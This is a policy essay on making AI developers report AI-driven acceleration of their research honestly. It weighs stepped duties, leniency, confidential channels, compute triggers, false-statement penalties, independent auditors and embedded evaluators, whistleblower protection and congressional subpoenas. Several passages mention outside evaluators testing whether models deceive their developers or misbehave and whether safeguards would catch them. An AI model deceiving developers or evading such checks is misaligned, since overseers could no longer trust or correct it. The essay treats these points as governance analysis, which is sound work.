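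Amodei has made detailed proposals for pacing AI development, and many of his rivals' senior staff want something similar. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in his newsletter a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In late September, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that AI pioneers and executives had warned that the world was unprepared for an intelligence explosion.

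The obvious explanation for these claims is that the developers are worried. A developer that sincerely wants officials to understand the danger has no reason to give a low figure. We would expect it to give everyone its best estimate, welcome outside checks, and declare that it has crossed a threshold even when it alone will bear the consequences. If it errs, it will probably overestimate. OpenAI's announcement about cyberattacks and Anthropic's declaration in November both fit this explanation.

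A developer that expects regulation anyway may ask for it in order to influence its content. George Stigler, whose view of regulation Watts and Zimmerman borrowed, argued that industries often obtain rules that suit them. Such a developer would publish high figures while legislators were deciding whether to act, propose tests it had designed itself, and become more careful with its numbers once they could lead to penalties. Pachocki's wish to turn the companies' own frameworks into law fits this fairly well. But he also wanted outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. Outside enforcement would take away a company's power to decide for itself whether it had crossed a threshold, which is the main advantage of having written the framework.

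Regulation can also hurt a developer's competitors more than the developer itself. Audits and reports cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so an established developer might support them to keep newcomers out. We would then expect it to emphasise dangers across the industry, and to play down its own acceleration if the rules would apply to the leader first. This motive doesn't explain the pacing proposals well, because limiting the pace at the frontier would restrain the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. Supporting such a limit would make more sense for a company that had fallen behind. California's law also fits this motive poorly, because it exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties.

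For now, a sincere developer and one that wants to shape the rules behave almost identically, since both gain from publishing high figures while lawmakers are undecided. Their behaviour should diverge once a law places a significant burden on developers that report high figures. The calls for regulation in 2026 are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were not trying to make AI look harmless that year, but much weaker evidence of what either company would report under a law that could delay its next model by several months.

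The evidence also comes mostly from the developers least likely to fit the hypothesis. Companies that want the public to worry about self-improvement have a reason to publish data on it, while those that would rather avoid new rules can say nothing. Meta and xAI have published far less about their own research than OpenAI and Anthropic, but commercial secrecy or having less to report could explain this equally well.

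## Which triggers and penalties make honest reporting pay?

A developer that publishes high figures today may stop once a high figure can delay its next model. How much it would understate them depends partly on how legislators write the rule. In the earlier reporting model, with a threshold of 2, a $100 million cost of crossing it and investors who reward speed, the developer understates every estimate between 2 and 2.4. Legislators could narrow that range by changing the cost of crossing the threshold, who decides whether a developer has crossed it, or what a developer risks by reporting a false figure.

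### Duties that rise in steps

Suppose legislators replace the single $100 million cost with four duties of $25 million each, which start at reported accelerations of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The developer can now save only $25 million by staying below any one step. For a step at T, it understates estimates up to

T + √(25/400) − 0.1 = T + 0.15

The table compares the two rules.

| Best estimate | Report with one line | Duties | Report with four steps | Duties |
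|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Just below 2 | None | Just below 2 | None |
| 2.3 | Just below 2 | None | 2.4 | A quarter |
| 2.6 | 2.7 | All | Just below 2.5 | A quarter |
| 2.7 | 2.8 | All | 2.8 | Half |
| 3.1 | 3.2 | All | Just below 3 | Half |

Replacing the single line with four steps cuts the largest understatement from 0.4 to 0.15, but it also gives developers just above each step a reason to understate. A developer at 2.6, which accepted crossing the single line and exaggerated slightly, now understates. The ranges in which developers understate total 0.6, up from 0.4.

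A cost that rose smoothly would produce more honest reports in this example. If it rose by $80 million for each unit of acceleration above 2, it would exactly cancel what investors pay for a higher figure, and the developer would report its true estimate from 2 up to about 3.2. But nobody knows what the real amount is. If the cost rose faster than what investors pay, the developer would understate every figure a little.

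Gradual duties also delay full protection. At an estimate of 2.7, a single threshold would require all the safeguards, while a four-step schedule would require only half. Legislators could start the steps lower, but that would burden developers whose research has barely sped up. Some duties are hard to divide. A 60-day wait before using a new model can be split into four steps of 15 days each, but a model with half the necessary security is still easy to steal.

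Another option is to make the duties cheaper. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an Institute for Progress report, proposes that developers respond to a crossing by moving staff and computing power away from the riskiest research. They could use them to serve customers or make AI safer. A company that can still earn money from its chips has less reason to hide a crossing than one that must leave them idle.

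### Leniency for developers that come forward

In 1994, the law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained how a government can get offenders to report themselves without encouraging more offences. Suppose the fine for a violation is $50 million and inspectors catch one violator in five, so a violator expects to lose $10 million. If the government charges those who confess slightly less than that, violators will confess. Breaking the rule still costs about as much as before, and inspectors no longer have to look for those who confessed. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, note that firms need a somewhat bigger discount if they must pay for audits to find their own violations.

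The same reasoning applies to a developer that has crossed a research threshold. Leave investors aside, and suppose officials discover an unreported crossing with probability q, then impose the usual duties, C, plus a fine, F. Reporting costs C and hiding costs q(C + F) on average, so honesty pays if

F ≥ C(1 − q)/q

If the cost C is $100 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine must be at least $400 million to make honest reporting pay. If the chance is 5%, the fine must be at least $1.9 billion. Waiving $50 million of the cost for developers that report themselves lowers the minimum fine at a 20% chance from $400 million to $150 million.

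Environmental regulators have tried this kind of leniency. In the 1990s the brewer Coors investigated its own operations in Colorado and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The state sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*). The state would never have known about the releases without the company's investigation, so other firms could reasonably conclude that they were better off not investigating their own operations.

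The US Environmental Protection Agency responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy. A firm escapes the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The firm may still have to repay what it gained from the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

Many firms disclosed violations, but mostly minor ones. Pfaff and colleagues found that 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting and record-keeping, compared with 17% of those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. One agency newsletter described 600 violations, of which 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. A similar policy for AI might lead companies to disclose many cases of late paperwork but not an acceleration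 of 2.3.

The threat of discovery also matters. Toffel and Short (2007) describe evidence in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* that companies were most likely to report themselves when they feared getting caught, for example after a recent inspection. Regulators then inspected those companies less often, and their compliance improved. In the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), their environmental performance also improved. But in another version of the research, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these benefits only at facilities with good past records.

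The most useful evidence for designing a discount comes from Guerrero and Innes, who compared industries across American states from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, as did laws that kept firms' audits out of court. Sweeping immunity raised pollution, apparently because firms had less reason to prevent it. For AI, this suggests waiving fines for a late or mistaken report while keeping the safeguards. But developers may mainly want to avoid the safeguards, in which case the discount won't change much.

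### Confidential reports with limited immunity

Pilots can report their own mistakes to a body that has no power to punish them. Under a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) programme that began in 1975, NASA receives the reports, removes the names and returns a strip of the form to the pilot as proof of filing. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) commits the FAA not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violations in the previous five years.

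*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this programme as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) stresses keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. European aviation law combines compulsory reporting with lenient treatment, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) takes as evidence that the two are compatible. There is less evidence that the American programme has made flying safer than its reputation suggests. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 government audit that found no formal national evaluation of the programme's effectiveness had been done.

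The programme would be hard to copy for reports of research acceleration. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but there are so few AI developers that officials could easily identify one from its figures. Developers also speed up their research on purpose, unlike a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake. Finally, safety officials can learn from a thousand anonymous reports without acting against any particular pilot, but an acceleration figure is useful largely because it shows which company may need stronger safeguards.

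Confidentiality alone could make understatement worse. Investors can't reward a figure they never see, so in the model b falls to zero and the developer understates estimates up to 2.5 instead of 2.4. If confidentiality also cut the cost of distortion to a quarter of its value, because fewer people could challenge the figure, the developer would understate estimates up to 3. A company that sells shares may have to tell investors about its acceleration anyway.

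A confidential channel is better suited to the commercially sensitive evidence behind the figure, such as test scores for unreleased models. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the US Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

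### Triggers that the developer does not estimate

A developer gains nothing from understating its acceleration figure if its duties depend on something it doesn't estimate. California's SB 53 bases duties on training compute, and the FRONTIER Act would base them on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Records of computing power are much easier to audit than opinions about productivity.

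Developers can still respond by changing what they do, as some American companies did to keep their public float below $75 million. They might train a model just under the limit and improve it afterwards. SB 53 addresses this by counting later fine-tuning towards the total, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. But a limit on training doesn't cover the computing power a company uses to run thousands of AI agents on its research.

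Compute is also a poor guide to the danger. In Anthropic's worked example, overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its usual rate, so a trigger based on compute would miss the acceleration. Meters on a data centre's power supply could show whether it was training models or running them, though Fist and colleagues warn that operators might disguise one as the other. Even without disguise, the meters might not distinguish agents doing research from agents serving customers, because both involve running finished models.

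Outside benchmarks measure progress more directly, but they can miss a speed-up inside one company. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had begun a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A trigger based on Epoch AI's results would not have applied that month, although Anthropic privately put its acceleration just below 2. A developer can also withhold its best model from outside testers, or put less effort into the skills they measure.

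Legislators could instead wait for a specific event. Fist and colleagues' examples include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or misaligned AI causing a set amount of harm. A developer would struggle to explain these away, but by then the faster research would already have produced the danger the duties were supposed to prevent.

### Duties for every leading developer

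A developer may fear falling behind its competitors more than it fears the duties. Suppose $70 million of the $100 million cost comes from rivals that carry on unrestricted. If one crossing imposes the same duties on every leading developer, the $70 million disappears and C falls to $30 million. The developer then understates estimates only up to about 2.17. If there is also a 50% chance that another developer will trigger the duties anyway, a low report saves the developer only $15 million on average, and the limit falls to about 2.09.

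This fairly simple change is a large improvement, but it creates new problems. A company that has fallen behind might exaggerate its own acceleration to slow the leader down. To prevent this, the law could require an outside review before one company's report binds the others. Developers might also press one another to keep their figures low, since a single honest report would now burden them all. And a developer far from the threshold could fairly object to being bound by a competitor's progress.

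American law also can't bind Chinese developers. Fist and colleagues warn that limits enforced only at home could put American companies at a disadvantage, which would bring back some of the competitive harm. They recommend developing ways to verify compliance with an international agreement, but the technology is immature, and by optimistic counts barely 50 people work on it.

### Penalties for misleading figures

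Unlike the other approaches, raising the cost of reporting false figures discourages exaggeration as well as understatement. If this cost quadruples in the model, the developer understates only estimates up to about 2.23, and its usual exaggeration falls from 0.1 to 0.025.

It is difficult to prove that a figure is misleading, and SB 53's good-faith exemption makes it harder. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the exemption while also cutting the maximum penalty by 90%. Suppose a developer's data support an acceleration of 1.43, 1.67 or 2.0, depending on the baseline, and it publishes 1.43. That figure is accurate for the baseline it used. The state would have to show that the choice of baseline misled readers about catastrophic risk, and that the developer had not chosen it reasonably and in good faith. Without internal messages explaining the choice, the case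 would probably fail.

The case would be much simpler if the law prescribed a method, naming the index, the baseline period, the date and the models to include. The state would then only have to show that the developer had left out a model or miscalculated. Fist and colleagues list measures that such a method could use, including how fast a company's models are improving, what is driving the improvement, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. But they want companies to publish these voluntarily and advise against a legal mandate.

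Any fixed method will become outdated. Anthropic used three versions of its acceleration test in the first seven months of 2026, and a legislature would find it harder to revise a method that often. A developer could also report a figure that was calculated correctly by the official method but that it knew understated the acceleration. The law could therefore require developers to report their own best estimate alongside the official figure and explain any large gap.

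It could also require a range and the probability that the true figure is above the threshold. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have told METR in August that it had plausibly passed a factor of 2 while telling the public only "not yet". A developer might respond with a range so wide that it could never be wrong. Officials could check whether its 80% ranges contained the true figure about 80% of the time, but this would be slow with only a few reports a year.

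Penalties for false statements can also encourage companies to stay silent. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thinks such a penalty is worthwhile if companies are required to say enough about catastrophic risk in the first place. A rule that treated a missing estimate as crossing the threshold would go further and remove the advantage of not measuring.

### If a report costs nothing

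Developers are more willing to report a high figure when the consequences are milder, but the report then puts less pressure on them to act. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, wanted the policies' thresholds to force companies to act. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company that had promised not to train a more capable model without certain protections would have to hurry to build them.

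The same pressure gave companies a reason to avoid declaring that they had crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this among the justifications for Anthropic's February rewrite, which removed most of the penalty for crossing. In November the company declared a crossing, which did not oblige it to stop anything. The model predicts such a declaration, but faster research and the share sale could also explain it.

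California's law has the same weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that when a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, the law doesn't require it to reduce that risk.

Legislators could try to separate reporting from safeguards by penalising only false figures and letting an agency decide what safeguards to require. But developers would expect the agency to read their reports, so they would still have a reason to understate their figures. The agency would probably get more honest figures if it promised not to act on a report for a year, but a developer working at twice its old speed would make two years of progress at the old pace before the agency could act.

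## Can outsiders check the reported figures?

A fine for reporting a false figure is a deterrent only if someone can find out that the figure is false. Regulators often leave the checking to private auditors, and often let the inspected firm choose and pay them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when firms neither choose nor pay their auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

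Gujarat requires many industrial plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to hire its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator at 473 plants.

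The researchers chose 233 of the plants at random. The regulator randomly assigned each one an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams later repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, like the readings from Chinese cities. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

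Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants that hadn't hired them. So the problem was mainly their incentives, not a shortage of honest auditors.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The back-checks also worked because a second team could put a probe in the same chimney. Nobody can measure research acceleration that way, so an auditor would have to rebuild the figure from the developer's own records.

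### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed in late 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. At Anthropic, a METR team has access much like an employee's, under the terms in the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has narrower terms at OpenAI, set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

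| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays | METR took no fee for its 2026 study | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the evaluator can see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past runs |
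| What the company can redact | Material in agreed categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the company can block | No veto over findings | All results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic's categories are fixed in advance, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company itself decides whether something belongs in one. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full findings, including the parts the public can't read.

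These terms still improve on OpenAI's earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers three other organisations and allows OpenAI to request publication delays. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited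 Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also concludes that the four agreements together fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

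The bigger gap is that none of the evaluators is assigned to check how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, or whether its models really fall below the "High" level for self-improvement. All four agreements concern whether the models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they didn't. If OpenAI were understating its acceleration, these evaluators would discover it only by accident.

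METR and Transluce are similar to the auditors in the Gujarat trial in that neither takes a fee from the company it examines. They differ much more in how they are selected, because they need the company to invite them back. A harsh report could therefore lose an evaluator the access its work depends on. METR severely criticised Anthropic's February report and got wider access afterwards, so this pressure doesn't seem to have silenced it. But that is one evaluator at one company, and its access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

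A government could assign evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on developers. Random assignment would be less useful than in Gujarat, because only a few organisations have the necessary skills and some already work for several developers. Back-checks, in which a second team redoes part of the first team's analysis, would be easier to copy. Anthropic says that by December 15 it will publish a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

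### The records an auditor would need

The internal data that METR reviewed at Anthropic are a good guide to what a proper audit would require. The table lists the most useful records and shows whether a developer could reasonably share them confidentially with a government.

| Record | What an auditor could check | Suitable for a government in confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated scores for every model, including internal ones | The pace of progress, and whether the developer left any models out | Yes |
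| Computing use by purpose | Whether larger training runs explain the progress | Yes, as totals |
| Research staff by team and month | Whether hiring explains it | Yes |
| Experiment logs | How much of the work AI did, and where it got stuck | As summary counts, with the logs themselves read at the company |
| Survey questions and raw answers | Whether the summary matches what staff said | Yes, without names |

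Measuring progress by release dates instead of the dates training finished can understate acceleration. Suppose a developer's capability index used to rise by 11 points a year. One model finished training on January 1 with a score of 150, and the next finished exactly a year later with a score of 172, so the rate doubled to 22 points a year. But the developer released the first model after two months of testing and the second after three, so the releases were 13 months apart. Using release dates, the rate is 22 × 12/13, or about 20.3 points a year, and the acceleration is 1.85 instead of 2. An outsider who knows only the release dates could not detect the difference.

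An auditor also needs to know that the list of models is complete. Computing records help with this, much as the social security records did in France. Suppose the developer's chips ran for 100 million hours in a quarter, but the training runs, experiments and customer traffic on its list account for only 85 million. Some of the other 15 million hours may have gone into a model that isn't on the list.

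Finally, the auditor could retest a few models chosen at random, but this would be difficult. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that repeating a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. EconoTimes reports that Solaiman also warned that a weaker model can beat a stronger one if the software around it is better, so the auditor would need the same software. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, as Lorica notes, so it had to rely partly on scores that Anthropic supplied.

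With all these records, an auditor could establish which models a developer had, when it had them and how well they scored, but two competent auditors could still disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused. The survey answers are a partial exception, because anyone with the raw answers could have found the miscounted response in Anthropic's February report.

GovAI wants governments to require companies to report several of these indicators, including the pace of progress and how they divide their research spending.

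### Checking without publishing

Developers object that these records would help their competitors and anyone trying to misuse or steal their models. Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing details of its computing and training. The objection is strong for experiment logs but much weaker for a headcount or a blank questionnaire. A log showing which ideas worked could save a competitor months of failed experiments. That would speed up the whole field, which is the opposite of what most people asking for these checks want.

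Outsiders can check a figure without publishing the evidence for it. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks and read loan files that the public never sees. Both read confidential material, but bank examiners work for a government that can order the bank to change course, while METR can only publish what Anthropic hasn't redacted.

In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

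In the same letter, Anthropic said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including the doubling. A company trying to hide a high figure would be unlikely to confirm it to Parliament, so commercial secrecy is the better explanation for the refusal. A committee that mostly works in public is also poorly suited to receiving trade secrets, even though it can take evidence in private. The UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, would be a more suitable recipient.

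Giving records to governments creates a security risk, because an agency that held detailed files on every leading developer would be a very attractive target for spies. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company and taking away only their conclusions, as METR largely did.

Confidential review also hinders scientific progress. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers can't develop good standards from judgements whose basis they aren't allowed to see. Cotra was writing about the danger of losing control of AI, but the point also applies to acceleration. METR's estimates varied widely depending on the analysis, and outside researchers might have good reasons to prefer some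 of them if they could see the data.

Confidential review works well for catching a developer that leaves out a model or publishes a figure below its own estimate, but it is a poor way to settle how acceleration should be measured. Publishing more of the method would help settle that question at little commercial cost. Developers could also release redacted evidence after a year or two, when competitors would gain much less from it.

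### Employees who report a low figure

An audit depends on the developer handing over the right records. Employees may know about records it withheld, and California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

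The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. An understated acceleration figure doesn't clearly meet either condition, since SB 53 doesn't treat faster research as a catastrophic risk in itself. But the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law by reporting the figure, which is far easier to show than an actual violation.

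An engineer who runs the training cluster may know the true dates and scores better than anyone, but might not count as responsible for safety. But California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of state or federal law. Since August 2026, European Union rules have also protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act. In both cases, the employee has to connect the low figure to a law that the company may have broken. Someone who just thinks 2.1 was a more honest estimate than 1.8 may have no protection.

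For a company that has sold shares to the public, securities law may offer a better route. Federal law protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. Shareholders have also used securities law against a company that made itself look less valuable. In *Basic v. Levinson*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, they sued because they had sold their shares too cheaply after the company falsely denied it was discussing a merger. Investors who sold after reading an understated acceleration figure could make a similar argument if they could show that the figure mattered to the share price.

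Legislators could make this much simpler by requiring developers to report their best estimate of acceleration. Knowingly reporting a lower figure would then be illegal, and existing rules would protect employees who exposed it.

### The case for a subpoena

Congress could demand the records without waiting for a whistleblower. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed this in *Subpoena Anthropic*, published in the magazine The Argument. Mowshowitz backed the idea four days after METR published.

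A committee could subpoena evidence that METR's study was not designed to collect, such as the drafts and forecasts behind the August risk report and any messages about how legislators would react. It could also question the people who wrote these documents, who would be committing a crime if they lied.

Anthropic could not refuse a congressional committee's subpoena just because the material contained trade secrets, although it could ask the committee to receive the material in closed session. The material would be less likely to stay secret than with an embedded evaluator, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A company can also delay for months by making the committee go to court. The party that controls a committee normally decides whether to issue a subpoena, so an investigation could easily turn into an attempt to embarrass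 a company it dislikes.

Singling out Anthropic would also discourage other developers from disclosing more. Congress knows what to ask for largely because Anthropic let METR in and allowed it to disclose that there were redactions. If that leads to a subpoena, a company like xAI, which publishes almost nothing about its research speed, has one more reason to keep evaluators out. Coors had a similar experience in Colorado when it investigated its own pollution. A committee could avoid the problem by asking every leading developer for the same records, starting with those that have disclosed least.
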